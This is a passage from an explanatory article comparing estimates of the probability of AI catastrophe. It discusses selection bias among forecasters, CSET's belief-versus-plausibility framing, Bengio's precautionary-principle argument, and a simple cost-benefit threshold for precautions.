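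Selection affects every group in the table. MIRI attracts people who think the risk is very high, because somebody who put it at 1% would have little reason to work there. Hinton and Bengio are in this comparison because they warned publicly about the risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. The sceptics were mostly people with a record of accurate forecasts, so the study cannot separate the effects of expertise, forecasting skill and social circle.

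Some people object to giving a number at all. Constantin reports that Huang called Hinton's 10–20% "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. But he also says that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, so the two men disagree less on this than they appear to.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* offers an alternative to a single probability, on the grounds that ignorance matters more than randomness in this subject. Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides you cannot see. Only one side certainly has a star, so 1/6 is a reasonable answer to how confident you should be that a star will come up. This number is called belief. Four sides might have a star, so 4/6 is a reasonable answer to whether one could come up. This number is called plausibility.

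This may explain some of the gap between the probabilities. Someone who reports only the danger that evidence has established will give a lower figure than someone who reports all the danger that evidence has not ruled out, even if they agree about every side of the die. The sceptics' preference for demonstrations over theory resembles the first approach. Yudkowsky takes neither approach, because he thinks he can see the hidden sides.

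### Precaution without a number

Bengio's case for caution does not depend on his 20% estimate. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle should apply because an AI catastrophe would be extremely severe and its likelihood is very hard to determine. The principle calls for evaluating a risk carefully before taking it and not experimenting in potentially catastrophic ways. Scientists have applied it to research on dangerous viruses and to geoengineering.

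Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain" in his FAQ. If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks the right response is to work them out. He calls his attitude "agnostic prudence". He offers readers the formula but tells them to average the result over a range of possible inputs, for example from a poll of experts.

The precautionary principle needs a minimum probability, because people can't take precautions against every disaster they can imagine. Bengio and colleagues set a rough one by calling the risk "non-negligible" and citing surveys in which many researchers put it above 10%. Their argument doesn't need a precise probability, but it would fail if the true probability were one in a trillion.

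How much the number matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and that some measure would halve its probability p. The measure is worth taking if

p × 0.5 × 10,000 > cost

If the measure costs 1 unit, as a reporting rule might, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.02%, so even the sceptics' 0.12% is enough. If it costs 100 units, as a long halt to AI development might, p has to exceed 2%. Hinton and Yudkowsky both put p above that level, and the sceptics put it below. One participant in the sceptical group saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of a disaster on this scale. That is true of low-cost measures, but not of a measure whose threshold lies between 1% and 25%.

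A precaution can also be dangerous. Bengio's FAQ considers the objection that fear of extinction could help an authoritarian government justify monitoring everyone's computers. He answers that such governments lack the checks that prevent reckless decisions, so protecting democracy also reduces the risk from AI. The objection is still a reason to choose precautions carefully, and people will have to estimate the harm they could do as well as the risk from AI.
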